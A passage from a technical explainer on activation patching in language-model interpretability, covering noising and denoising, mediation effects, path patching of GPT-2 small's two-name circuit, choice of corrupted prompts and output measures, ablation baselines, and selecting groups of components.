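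A circuit may need both heads or only one, depending on which prompt the researcher calls clean. The two prompts about Mary and John are equally ordinary sentences, so either could be the clean one. Suppose the model answers "Mary" only if both heads carry the signal for Mary, and otherwise answers "John". Then both heads are needed for "Mary", but either head is enough for "John". Copying a value from the Mary prompt into the John prompt gives the same result whichever prompt is clean, but it is called denoising if the Mary prompt is clean and noising if the John prompt is.

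In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched GPT-2 small for the connections between components that matter in the two-name task, once by noising and once by denoising. They labelled a connection "AND" if they found it only by noising, "OR" if only by denoising, and "ADDER" if by both. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Removing one AND connection had about the same effect as removing two. Removing one OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections had a much larger effect than removing one.

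These results match the small circuits above. The OR connections into a component also came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions. However, the labels depend on the two searches returning similar numbers of connections. If the noising search keeps many more, some ADDER connections will appear only in its results and be mislabeled as AND. The ADDER connections also contributed considerably more to the output than the others, so in this task both directions found many of the most important connections.

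### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean for a patch

Researchers often describe denoising as a test of whether a component is sufficient and noising as a test of whether it is necessary. Both terms apply only to a given pair of prompts. A component is sufficient if patching its clean value into the corrupted run restores the clean answer, and necessary if patching its corrupted value into the clean run removes that answer.

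An invented circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows how much depends on the pair. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head and one neuron. The head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and the neuron raises the logit of "Prize" if it finds both words there. The results of patching the head depend on which words the corrupted prompt replaces:

| Corrupted prompt | Denoising the head | Noising the head |
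|---|---|---|
| Two random words | No effect | Removes "Prize" |
| A random word, then "Peace" | Restores "Prize" | Removes "Prize" |
| "Nobel", then a random word | No effect | No effect |

The head does the same job whichever words are changed, but whether it counts as necessary or sufficient depends on that choice. When both words are replaced with random ones, the head is necessary but not sufficient, because its clean output supplies "Nobel" but "Peace" is still missing. When only the first word is changed, the head is both necessary and sufficient, because "Peace" is already in place. When only the second word is changed, the head is neither, because it copies "Nobel" in both runs and the patch replaces its output with an identical one.

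A component can also be sufficient without performing most of the computation. Denoising the neuron restores "Prize" with any of these corrupted prompts, because the neuron's clean value already reflects what the head did in the clean run. In general, the clean activation of a late-layer component was computed from clean versions of everything before it. Denoising can therefore succeed with only a cross-section of the circuit, a set of components that together carry all the required information at one stage, without revealing which components produced that information.

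### Effects of a change in the prompt

Causal mediation analysis has more exact names for these quantities. Vig and colleagues define three effects of editing a prompt. In their example, "The nurse said that", the output measure, y, is the probability of "he" divided by the probability of "she". The mediator, z, is the internal value under study, such as a neuron's activation.

The total effect is the proportional change in y when "man" replaces "nurse" and the model recomputes everything. The natural direct effect is the change when "man" replaces "nurse" but z keeps its value from the "nurse" run. It measures how much of the edit's influence does not pass through z. The natural indirect effect is the change when the prompt still contains "nurse" but z takes its value from the "man" run. In symbols:

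total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

natural direct effect = y(man, z from nurse) / y(nurse) − 1

natural indirect effect = y(nurse, z from man) / y(nurse) − 1

The ratios of 0.14 and 13.1 give a total effect of about 92.6. The table adds invented ratios for one neuron to illustrate the other two effects.

| Prompt | Neuron's value from | Ratio y | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | nurse | 0.14 | |
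| man | man | 13.1 | Total: 92.6 |
| man | nurse | 12.0 (invented) | Natural direct: 84.7 |
| nurse | man | 0.28 (invented) | Natural indirect: 1.0 |

The direct and indirect effects add up to 85.7, which is 6.9 short of the total, because patching the neuron has a different effect in each direction. Setting it to its "man" value in the "nurse" run raises the ratio by 0.14, an effect of 1.0. Setting it to its "nurse" value in the "man" run lowers the ratio by 1.1, an effect of 7.9 on the same scale. If the "man" prompt is the clean one, these are the neuron's denoising and noising effects, and they differ by the same 6.9. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total only if patching in both directions gives effects of the same size.

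For a head in the small circuits above, the total effect of changing the prompt is 1. If either head suffices, the direct and indirect effects are each 1 and add up to 2. If both heads are needed, each effect is 0.

Vig and colleagues tested whether the two directions agree for attention weights, using sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". They changed "she" to "he" and measured the effect on the output by comparing the continuations "was screaming", which suits the farmer, and "was caring", which suits the nurse. Across all heads and sentences, a straight line fitted to the effects in the two directions had a slope of 1.04 and accounted for 78 per cent of the variation. The two directions therefore mostly agreed, although the model's design does not guarantee this.

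The choice of mediator determines which effects count as direct. When the mediator was the attention weights of all heads together, the direct effect included everything else that changes with the pronoun. For instance, the word "he" might make "was caring" less likely regardless of where any head attends. The indirect effect was larger than the direct effect in all but the smallest of the five GPT-2 models tested.

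### One measurement with two names

In mediation analysis as Vig and colleagues use it, the cause is the edit to the prompt, and a head is one route by which the edit affects the output. Many patching papers instead treat the change in the head's value as the cause. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect of a component as the change in the output from replacing the component's value and letting the rest of the network recompute, which is an ordinary patch. The same measurement is therefore an indirect effect of the prompt edit in the first usage and a total effect of the head in the second.

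| Experiment | Name if the prompt is the cause | Name if the head is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt and recompute everything | Total effect | |
| Change the prompt but keep the head's old value | Natural direct effect | |
| Keep the prompt, change the head's value and recompute later components | Natural indirect effect | Total effect |
| Keep the prompt, change the head's value and hold later components fixed | Part of the indirect effect | Direct effect |

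The direct effect is the part of the head's total effect that does not pass through later components. Researchers can calculate it without another run of the model, because each component adds its output to the residual stream. The one complication is that the model divides the stream by a measure of its size, σ, before computing the logits. If σ stays fixed, the direct effect on the logit difference is:

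direct effect = (a′ − a) · u / σ

Here a is the head's original output at the last position, a′ is the patched output, and u is the direction in the stream that raises the logit of "Mary" relative to "John". A head that acts only at an earlier position has zero direct effect, however important it is, because its output can reach the last position only through later heads.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* points out that the total and direct effects of a head are equal if no later component depends on that head.

 
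That 2024 paper therefore uses the gap between them to measure how far later components make up for a change to the head.

The total and direct effects can differ greatly. McGrath and colleagues compared them for whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter language model, on 1,209 prompts about facts. For most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect, because later layers partly compensated for the change. They had expected the total effect to be at least as large, since a patch also disturbs the later layers that use the patched output. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, so a ranking by direct effect alone would have missed them.

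The terms "direct effect" and "indirect effect" can be confusing. In *HydraHead*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) wanted to know which attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B should keep full attention when they converted the rest to a more efficient kind. They patched each head while holding the outputs of later attention layers at their clean values, so that later heads could not compensate. They call the result a direct effect but label the score "IE", the usual abbreviation for indirect effect. Both names are defensible, because the score is a direct effect of the head and part of the indirect effect of the prompt.

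### Path patching

A direct effect goes straight from a component to the output. Path patching can also measure effects along other routes, such as from one head to the queries of another. Wang and colleagues introduced it in 2022 to work out how GPT-2 small does the two-name task. They number layers and heads from zero, so head 9.6 is the seventh head in the tenth layer.

Suppose the question is whether head 8.6, the sender, affects the answer through the queries of head 9.9, the receiver. The procedure uses the original sentence about Mary and John and a second sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names. It takes four runs:

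1. Run the model on the second sentence and save the sender's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save the output of every head.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output from the second sentence. Hold every other head at its saved output, let the MLPs recompute, and record the query that the receiver would now compute at the last position.
4. Run the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's query to the recorded one. Let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

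Holding the other heads fixed in the third run blocks any route from the sender to the receiver through another head. In the fourth run, the sender has its original output again, so it can affect the answer only through the receiver's query. This is a form of noising, and a fall in the logit difference means the route helps the model give the right name. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. The third run recomputes the MLPs, so what Wang and colleagues call a direct path can pass through them. McGrath and colleagues hold the MLPs fixed as well.

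Path patching can distinguish two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, component A may affect the output only through component B, or it may write to the output directly while B amplifies A's signal. Patching A changes the output in both cases, but patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second.

### Tracing the two-name circuit backwards

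Wang and colleagues started at the output and repeatedly searched for the heads that affected those they had already found.

| Receiver | Main senders | What the senders do |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | Attend to "Mary" and copy it |
| Queries of the name movers | S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | Reduce attention to "John" |
| Values of the S-inhibition heads | Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Signal that "John" has appeared before, and where |
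| Keys of the induction heads | Previous token heads (2.2, 4.11) | Record which token came just before |

The researchers looked for components that affect the name movers' queries, rather than their keys or values. The names appear early in the sentence, before the model can tell which one will be repeated, so their keys probably contain little information about the answer. The values seemed only to carry the name to copy. When the researchers patched the paths from all four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

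The S-inhibition heads could direct this attention by passing on the repeated name itself or the position where it first appears. To separate the two, the researchers built sentences that changed one kind of information or both, and copied the four heads' outputs on these sentences into the original run. This was ordinary activation patching, with all later components recomputed. The table gives the resulting logit differences.

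| Information about the name | Original position | Reversed position |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Other name in the sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone made the model give the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one, while substituting the other name only halved the logit difference. The name movers thus rely on both the position and the name to avoid, but more on the position.

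The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, including heads that lower the logit of the right name and backup heads that take over when the name movers are missing. When the researchers replaced the values of all other heads with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the model's logit difference, so it is nearly sufficient for the task. But it is incomplete. When they removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, the two logit differences were up to 3.09 apart for some choices of heads. The circuit therefore leaves out components that the model can use when others are missing.

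Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by detecting which name is repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers added a sentence about Mary between the two clauses, and the share of cases in which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one rose from 0.7 to 23.4 per cent. Adding a sentence about John instead gave 0.4 per cent, so the extra length was not the cause. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

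### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from the input to the output. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, that each add their result to the stream. Its output is:

f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving each appearance its own label makes it possible to change one path at a time:

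f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test the claim that the path through both layers does not matter, a researcher sets x₃ to a different input and leaves the other three unchanged. If the claim is right, the output should stay the same. The researcher can also change every path that an explanation treats as unimportant at once. Noising can test whether a single component is necessary or, when applied to everything outside a set of components, whether that set is sufficient.

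A set of components can pass this test and still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. If five components always agree, any three determine the result, so a set containing only three of them passes the test even though the model uses all five.

The researchers applied the test to induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. In the standard explanation, a head in the first layer marks each token with the one before it, and an induction head then finds the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it. The paths in this explanation scored 28.2 per cent, on a scale where 0 per cent is no better than treating the induction heads as irrelevant and 100 per cent matches the model's performance on every example. The score rose to 73.5 per cent after the researchers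 added further paths, including ones that let the heads match several recent tokens instead of one. They also found that one of the two induction heads repeated earlier tokens even when there was no matching sequence to continue.

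## Choosing the second prompt and the output measure

Patching a component has no effect if its value is the same in both runs, even if the model relies on it heavily. This is true of the head that copied "Nobel" in both runs. Patching can therefore find only components whose values differ between the two prompts, so the choice of second prompt determines what the experiment tests.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". If the second prompt is "The Louvre is in", patching finds components that handle the landmark. If it is the first prompt in Italian, patching finds components that handle the language and may miss those that recall the fact. Comparing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of" can find components that identify the person, but not those that signal that the answer is a country,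 because they behave the same way in both runs.

### Two second prompts, two sets of heads

Zhang and Nanda tried two second prompts on the two-name task. They denoised each head of GPT-2 small and counted a head as found if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean over all heads. The table lists the heads they found using the logit difference as the output measure, with the earlier sentence about Mary and John as the clean prompt.

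| Names in the second prompt | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Mary and John, then Mary | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Alice and Bob, then John | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | 10.7, 11.10 |

With the first prompt, they found three of the four S-inhibition heads, which steer attention away from the repeated name, but only one of the three name movers. With the second, they found all three name movers and no S-inhibition heads, probably because "Mary" does not appear in the second prompt. Restoring an S-inhibition head cannot bring back the answer if later heads have no "Mary" to copy, whereas restoring a name mover writes "Mary" directly into the residual stream.

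Neither list is complete, so Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting different words where the task allows it. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest exploring with small changes, which narrow down what each component tracks, and confirming a whole circuit with a wide range of changes.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) uses two kinds of second prompt to sort heads by function. The prompts describe everyday situations, such as a painting that is north of someone who then turns around. Some second prompts change the relation, for example from north to south, which also changes the right answer. Others change a detail that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the painting with a mountain. Studdiford and Lupyan ranked the heads of Gemma 4 12B by how much more one kind of swap changed the logit difference than the other.

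Setting the outputs of the detail-sensitive heads to zero made the model's answers much less similar to those of human participants, but doing the same to the relation-sensitive heads had less effect than removing random heads. Ranking heads by the difference between their responses to the two kinds of change leaves out heads that respond strongly to both.

### Swapping the letter or the text of an answer

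To answer a multiple-choice question, a model must find the right option and then give its letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) separated these steps with two kinds of second prompt. Suppose the clean question has the options "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and the answer is white. One second prompt swaps the letters, giving "(B) white" and "(A) grey". The other swaps the texts, giving "(A) grey" and "(B) white". Both change the right letter from A to B.

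They patched the residual stream at the line break after an option. Because "white" had swapped letters with another option, the saved state for "(A) white" could go to the line with the same text or the line with the same letter. They tried both, and did the same for the other option. The table gives the share of the clean answer's logit that patching recovered.

| Swapped in the second prompt | Line that receives the state | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B |
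|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Same text | 1.02 | 0.76 |
| Letters | Same letter | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Texts | Same text | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Texts | Same letter | 0.18 | 0.91 |

The text swap shows that, in Llama, the state works much less well on a line with different text. A researcher who used only the letter swap might conclude that it works equally well on either line. Different text causes no such drop in Qwen, where the highest score comes from the combination that fails in Llama.

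A whole residual stream state carries both the letter and the text, so Wong and colleagues also patched a single direction in it that a classifier had learned to use to tell right options from wrong ones. Patching this direction into the line with the same letter recovered 0.87 and 0.75 in Llama for the two swaps, and 0.45 and 0.38 in Qwen. Patching it into the line with the same text never recovered more than 0.05. This may be because "white" is the right option in both prompts, so the direction already has a similar value on that line and the patch changes little.

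They then patched the directions that distinguish the four possible answers. For both swaps, this had almost no effect at the line break after the last option but a large one at the opening bracket just before the answer. This places the final choice of letter at the bracket. It does not identify the heads responsible, because the researchers patched the residual stream rather than individual heads.

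### What to put in place of the original value

Finding a well-matched second prompt can be difficult, and researchers also use other sources of replacement values.

| Replacement | What it removes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Value from a matched prompt | What differs between the two prompts | Needs a suitable pair |
| Value from a run with noise added to word vectors | Much of the information about those words | Can disrupt the model's normal processing |
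| Value from an unrelated prompt | Everything specific to the original prompt | Adds information about another prompt |
| Mean over many prompts | Everything specific to the original prompt | May not match any real prompt |
| Zero | Also what all the prompts have in common | May be far from any normal value |

Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 on the clean prompt, 8 on the matched prompt and 9 on average. Patching in the matched value changes the neuron by 2 and patching in the mean changes it by 1, but setting it to zero changes it by 10. Most of the change of 10 removes something that all the prompts share, such as a signal that a name comes next. A large effect from setting the neuron to zero therefore doesn't show that it distinguishes one name from another.

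Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can harm the output. It can delete information that later components need, or it can give them false or contradictory information, which the paper calls spoofing. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson searched for the constant value that harms the output least. Every constant deletes the same information about the prompt, so if one constant does more harm than another, the extra harm must come from spoofing.

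They compared the methods on the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, using the two-name task. Their matched prompts replaced the names with random ones. The middle column gives the rank correlation with the matched-prompt results, where 1 means both methods put the components in the same order. The last column gives, for the median component, the effect of the best constant as a share of each method's effect.

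| Replacement | Agreement with matched prompts | Best constant's share |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.590 | 11.1% |
| Value from another random prompt of the task | 0.828 | 17.7% |
| Mean | 0.825 | 33.0% |
| Best constant | 0.907 | 100% |

For a typical component, almost nine tenths of the effect of setting it to zero thus came from spoofing. Li and Janson also object to matched prompts because constructing them takes judgement, and for broad behaviours there may be no suitable pair. A value from a matched prompt still contains whatever the two prompts share, so substituting it removes only part of the component's information.

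*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares circuits found with different replacement values. Its score measures how far a circuit's logit difference is from the full model's, averaged over circuits of different sizes, so 0 is best. For GPT-2 small on the two-name task, circuits found with matched prompts scored 0.03, compared with 0.29 for the mean, 0.30 for the best constant and 0.75 for random circuits. The scores were much closer in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, with 0.15 for matched prompts, 0.18 for the mean and 0.16 for the best constant. The scoring also used matched prompts, which favours circuits found with them.

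The choice also affects how complete a known circuit appears. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that the two-name circuit scored lower when researchers replaced everything outside it with values from individual random-name prompts instead of the mean over those prompts, and that the score rose with the number of prompts in the mean. The 87 per cent that Wang and colleagues reported for this circuit therefore depends partly on their use of averages.

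### Measuring the change in the output

Researchers mostly use four continuous measures. The first two are the probability of the right answer and its logarithm. The third is the logit difference, and the fourth is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities of all tokens. If P is the clean run's distribution and Q is another run's, the divergence is:

D(P‖Q) = Σₜ P(t) ln (P(t) / Q(t))

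The divergence between a run's output distribution and the clean run's is zero if the two distributions are identical. The patch effect is how much the patch lowers this divergence.

The measures can disagree about the same patch. Take the earlier invented runs, in which the logits of "Mary" and "John" were 15.2 and 12.0 in the clean run and 11.9 and 14.7 in the corrupted run. Suppose all other tokens together are as probable as the leading name. In the corrupted run, the probability of "Mary" is then:

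e^11.9 / (e^11.9 + e^14.7 + e^14.7) = 0.030

Suppose that patching one head raises the logit of "Mary" by 1.5, patching another lowers it by 1.5, and neither patch changes any other logit.

| Output measure | Effect of first head | Effect of second head |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | +1.50 | −1.50 |
| Log probability of "Mary" | +1.40 | −1.48 |
| Probability of "Mary" | +0.090 | −0.023 |
| Reduction in KL divergence | +0.64 | −0.71 |

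The two heads change the logit by the same amount, but the first changes the probability about four times as much. The probability of the right name, "Mary", starts at 0.030 and cannot fall below zero, so no patch can reduce it by more than 0.030, however much it lowers the logit.

Zhang and Nanda missed head 11.10 in GPT-2 small, which works against the right name, when they measured effects by probability. The right name had an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run, so patching a head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head needed an effect below −0.027 to count as harmful, and head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022. They found the head with both logit difference and KL divergence.

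Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference, which Heimersheim and Nanda also trust most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, so their contributions to the logits roughly add up too. But adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by one percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, whereas probability and log probability can rise because the model becomes more likely to give a name at all. Log probability also barely rises once the answer is nearly certain.

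The logit difference can also mislead. In the corrupted run, the wrong name has a much higher logit than the correct one, so a patch that merely disrupts the model may lower the wrong name's logit and look like a partial recovery. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this. The KL divergence includes changes in any token's probability, which is useful for studying the whole output, but some of those changes are unrelated to the task.

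### Noise against token replacement

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared these measures under two kinds of corruption. One replaced a word with a similar one. The other added random noise to the word's vector, with a standard deviation three times that of the model's word vectors. For the two-name task, they applied each to the name in the second clause.

| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
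|---|---|---|---|
| Other name | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Other name | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Other name | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

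Two of the noise results list head 0.10 as harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps by detecting the repeated name. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise disrupts this early head, which reads the altered word vector directly. The noise also disrupts the name movers, which give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58 on clean prompts. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference after noise, compared with 1.04 after a name swap.

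The difference was larger on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a later year. Replacing "45" with "01" identified five heads, four of which earlier studies had also found. Using noise instead identified eight heads, including only three of those five.

Noise can also make an effect look more concentrated. Zhang and Nanda patched several adjacent MLP layers at a time in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. At the last token of the subject, the largest effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word replacement. But on addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, replacement gave peaks up to four times as high as noise did, so there is no simple correction for the difference.

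The choice of measure also affected which words seemed important for recalling facts. The table compares the total effect at the subject's last token and at its middle tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Meng and colleagues used noise for the second prompt and probability as the output measure when they concluded that the last subject token plays a special role. The evidence for this is weaker with the logit difference, and when the logit difference is used with noise, the middle tokens have a larger total effect than the last subject token.

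### Choices in recent studies

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly use matched prompts, but they match them in different ways. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) pairs questions such as "Which country has Rome as its capital?" and "Which country has Paris as its capital?", and lists the same allowed answers in both prompts. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies models that change their answer because of a misleading cue, such as a suggested answer, and takes the replacement values from the same question without the cue. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) pairs persuasive prompts with anonymised versions.

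In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) combined two methods. They used prompts minimally altered to change the answer to select components, then tested those components by setting their values to zero. They repeated the tests with mean values and reached the same conclusions.

The choice of measure depends on the kind of output. Mueller and colleagues use the logit difference because each prompt in their tasks has a right answer. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) uses KL divergence because it studies longer responses, where no single pair of tokens captures the change. Patching two sets of tokens together reduced the divergence by 16.2 per cent in Gemma-4-E4B and 19.3 per cent in a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek had trained to reason. The prompts could differ in length, so the study matched positions in the response rather than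 the prompt.

Another prompt can serve as a control. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) compares real values with random ones on 32 mathematical word problems. The comparison can show that not every disturbance has the same effect, but random values may also fail because they are unlike anything the model normally produces. Wessel used a closer control in the study of pattern completion, taking values from a prompt with the same rule and number of examples but different words. If those values work just as well, the heads must be carrying something other than the particular words.

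### Averaging over prompts

A component can help on some prompts and hurt on others. If Iᵢ is its effect on prompt pair i, the ordinary average over n pairs keeps the signs, while the average size ignores them:

signed average = (1/n) Σᵢ Iᵢ

average size = (1/n) Σᵢ |Iᵢ|

The table shows three hypothetical attention heads tested on 100 prompts. The second favours whichever name comes first, so it helps when that name is the correct answer and hurts when it is not. The third matters only for one rare name.

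| Head | Effects on 100 prompts | Signed average | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0.1 on all | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Favours first name | +2 on 50, −2 on 50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| One name only | 4 on two, 0 on the rest | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The signed average misses the second head entirely, although it affects every prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, therefore take absolute values before averaging. They measure cancellation with a ratio that is 0 if all effects have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely:

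cancellation ratio = 1 − |Σᵢ Iᵢ| / Σᵢ |Iᵢ|

They found that cancellation was common on the two-name task. It could also affect Studdiford and Lupyan's signed scores, because changing an irrelevant detail can raise the logit difference on one prompt and lower it on another. A head that responds strongly to such details could then score near zero.

Taking absolute values hides whether a component helps or hurts, and it makes small incidental effects in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Mueller and colleagues use separate scores for finding components that help and for finding any component with a strong effect.

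Recovery scores raise a separate problem because dividing before averaging gives a different result from dividing after. Suppose a patch has an effect of 1 on each of two pairs, and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 2 for the first pair and 10 for the second. The recoveries are 0.5 and 0.1, which average 0.3. Dividing the total effect by the total gap gives 2/12, or about 0.17. The first method weights pairs equally, while the second gives more weight to pairs with a large gap.

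The third head in the table has by far the largest effect on a single prompt, but both the plain average and the average of absolute values rank it below a head that barely changes anything. Averaging separately for each name would reveal its effect. Li and Subramani instead used gradient-based estimates to select the top 10 per cent of components for each of 1,000 prompts, then kept those that appeared in at least half of the selections. Among attention heads and whole MLPs, a median of 88.6 per cent of the components selected for a single prompt belonged to this shared set. Among individual neurons, the median was only 3.9 per cent, so a list of shared neurons leaves out nearly all of those selected for a typical prompt.

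## Patching groups of components and choosing the groups

Patching one component at a time can miss components that back each other up or that work only in combination, so researchers also patch several components in the same run and measure their joint effect.

If E is the patch effect, the interaction between components A and B is the part of their joint effect that their separate effects do not account for:

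interaction = E(A and B) − E(A) − E(B)

For a larger group, the formula subtracts the separate effects of all the members. An interaction of zero means the effects are additive. In a denoising experiment, a positive interaction means the components restore more together than the sum of their separate effects, and a negative one means their effects overlap.

The effects of the two heads can overlap because the heads are duplicates, so that either one is enough, or because they form a chain, in which the first head affects the output only through the second. The table uses invented effects to compare these two cases with a pair in which both heads are needed.

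| Arrangement | Denoise either head | Denoise both | Noise either head | Noise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |
| Chain | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
| Both needed | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

In the chain, patching both heads replaces the second head's output with its clean value. That value already includes the first head's influence, so patching the first head as well adds nothing. Denoising gives the same numbers for duplicate heads and for a chain, so noising is needed to tell them apart.

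### Groups by layer, position and role

The simplest group is a whole layer, but the effects of its heads can partly cancel out. In layer 10 of GPT-2 small, for example, head 10.0 raises the logit of the right name in the two-name task and head 10.7 lowers it. If two such heads had effects of 0.8 and −0.7, the layer would score about 0.1 and look unimportant. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, report that in every model they tested, about half of the heads or neurons raised their output measure and the other half lowered it.

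A single layer of a large model may have too small an effect to measure, so some researchers patch a window of adjacent layers. To trace factual recall, Meng and colleagues patched ten MLP layers at a time. Zhang and Nanda compared window patching with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects, and found that windows gave higher peaks on factual prompts in GPT-2 XL.

A window scores higher than the sum of its single-layer effects when its layers must be patched together to have their full effect. It scores lower when the layers form a chain, because the sum then counts the same influence more than once. The higher peaks therefore suggest that the MLP layers interact positively on these prompts. But a window's score doesn't show which of its layers matter. One important layer raises the score of every window that contains it, so with five-layer windows it can look like a broad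 region. Plotting the single-layer effects next to the window effects makes this visible.

Patching the residual stream at one token groups everything that earlier layers have written there. This shows where information is, but not which components put it there. It can also miss information that several tokens share. If both tokens of a two-token name carry the same information, restoring either one may be enough, and corrupting only one may have no effect.

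Researchers can also group components that they believe have the same role, such as the four S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. The result of patching such a group depends on how accurately researchers identified its members. For example, if they missed a backup head, noising the known members will understate how much the model relies on that role.

When a search can choose between different kinds of component, the size of the units affects which ones it picks. When Yan and colleagues searched heads and MLP neurons together, the search picked neurons almost exclusively. GPT-2 medium has 24,576 neurons by their count and only 384 heads, and the neurons also had a much larger combined effect. When the researchers instead treated all the neurons in a layer as one component, a search for ten components in LLaMA-13B chose eight heads and two MLP layers on simple sums such as "x = 5, y = 2, x +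 y =".

### Top-k and greedy selection

Top-k selection chooses the k components with the largest individual effects. This would be the best group of k if a group's effect were the sum of its components' effects. Greedy selection starts with the component that has the largest effect, then repeatedly adds the one that most increases the group's effect.

Suppose we want to choose two of three heads. Heads A and A′ are duplicates, with an effect of 0.6 each and 0.6 together, and head B is independent, with an effect of 0.5.

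| Group | Effect |
|---|---|
| A and A′ | 0.6 |
| A and B | 1.1 |
| A′ and B | 1.1 |

Top-k selection chooses A and A′, because each has a larger effect than B, and the pair has a total effect of 0.6. Greedy selection also starts with A or A′. The duplicate would then add nothing, while B would add 0.5, so greedy selection chooses B next and reaches a total effect of 1.1.

Now suppose that patching head C or head D alone has an effect of 0, patching both has an effect of 1.0, and patching a third head, E, has an effect of 0.1.

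| Group | Effect |
|---|---|
| C and D | 1.0 |
| C and E | 0.1 |
| D and E | 0.1 |

Greedy selection starts with E. Neither C nor D then adds anything, so it ends with an effect of 0.1, as top-k selection does. If the limit were three heads, the effect would stay at 0.1 with the second head and jump to 1.1 with the third. A researcher who stopped when the effect stopped rising would miss the jump. Working backwards avoids the problem here. It starts with all three heads and drops E, the head whose removal reduces the effect least, which leaves C and D.

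Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible effect if two conditions hold. The first is that adding a component never lowers the group's effect. The second is that a component never adds more to a larger group than to a smaller group inside it. The duplicates meet both conditions. The pair C and D breaks the second, because D adds nothing alone but adds 1.0 once C is in the group.

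### Ten heads out of 144

Vig and colleagues used both methods in 2020 to find groups of attention heads involved in gender bias. Their sentences, such as the one about the nurse and the farmer, came from the WinoBias dataset, and the source run replaced "she" with "he". The effect was again the proportional change in a ratio, here the probability of a continuation that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of one that fits it.

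The researchers copied only attention weights. The prompts differ only in their last word, a pronoun, so the weights differ only in the row for that word. A patch therefore makes the model attend from "she" with the weights it would have used for "he".

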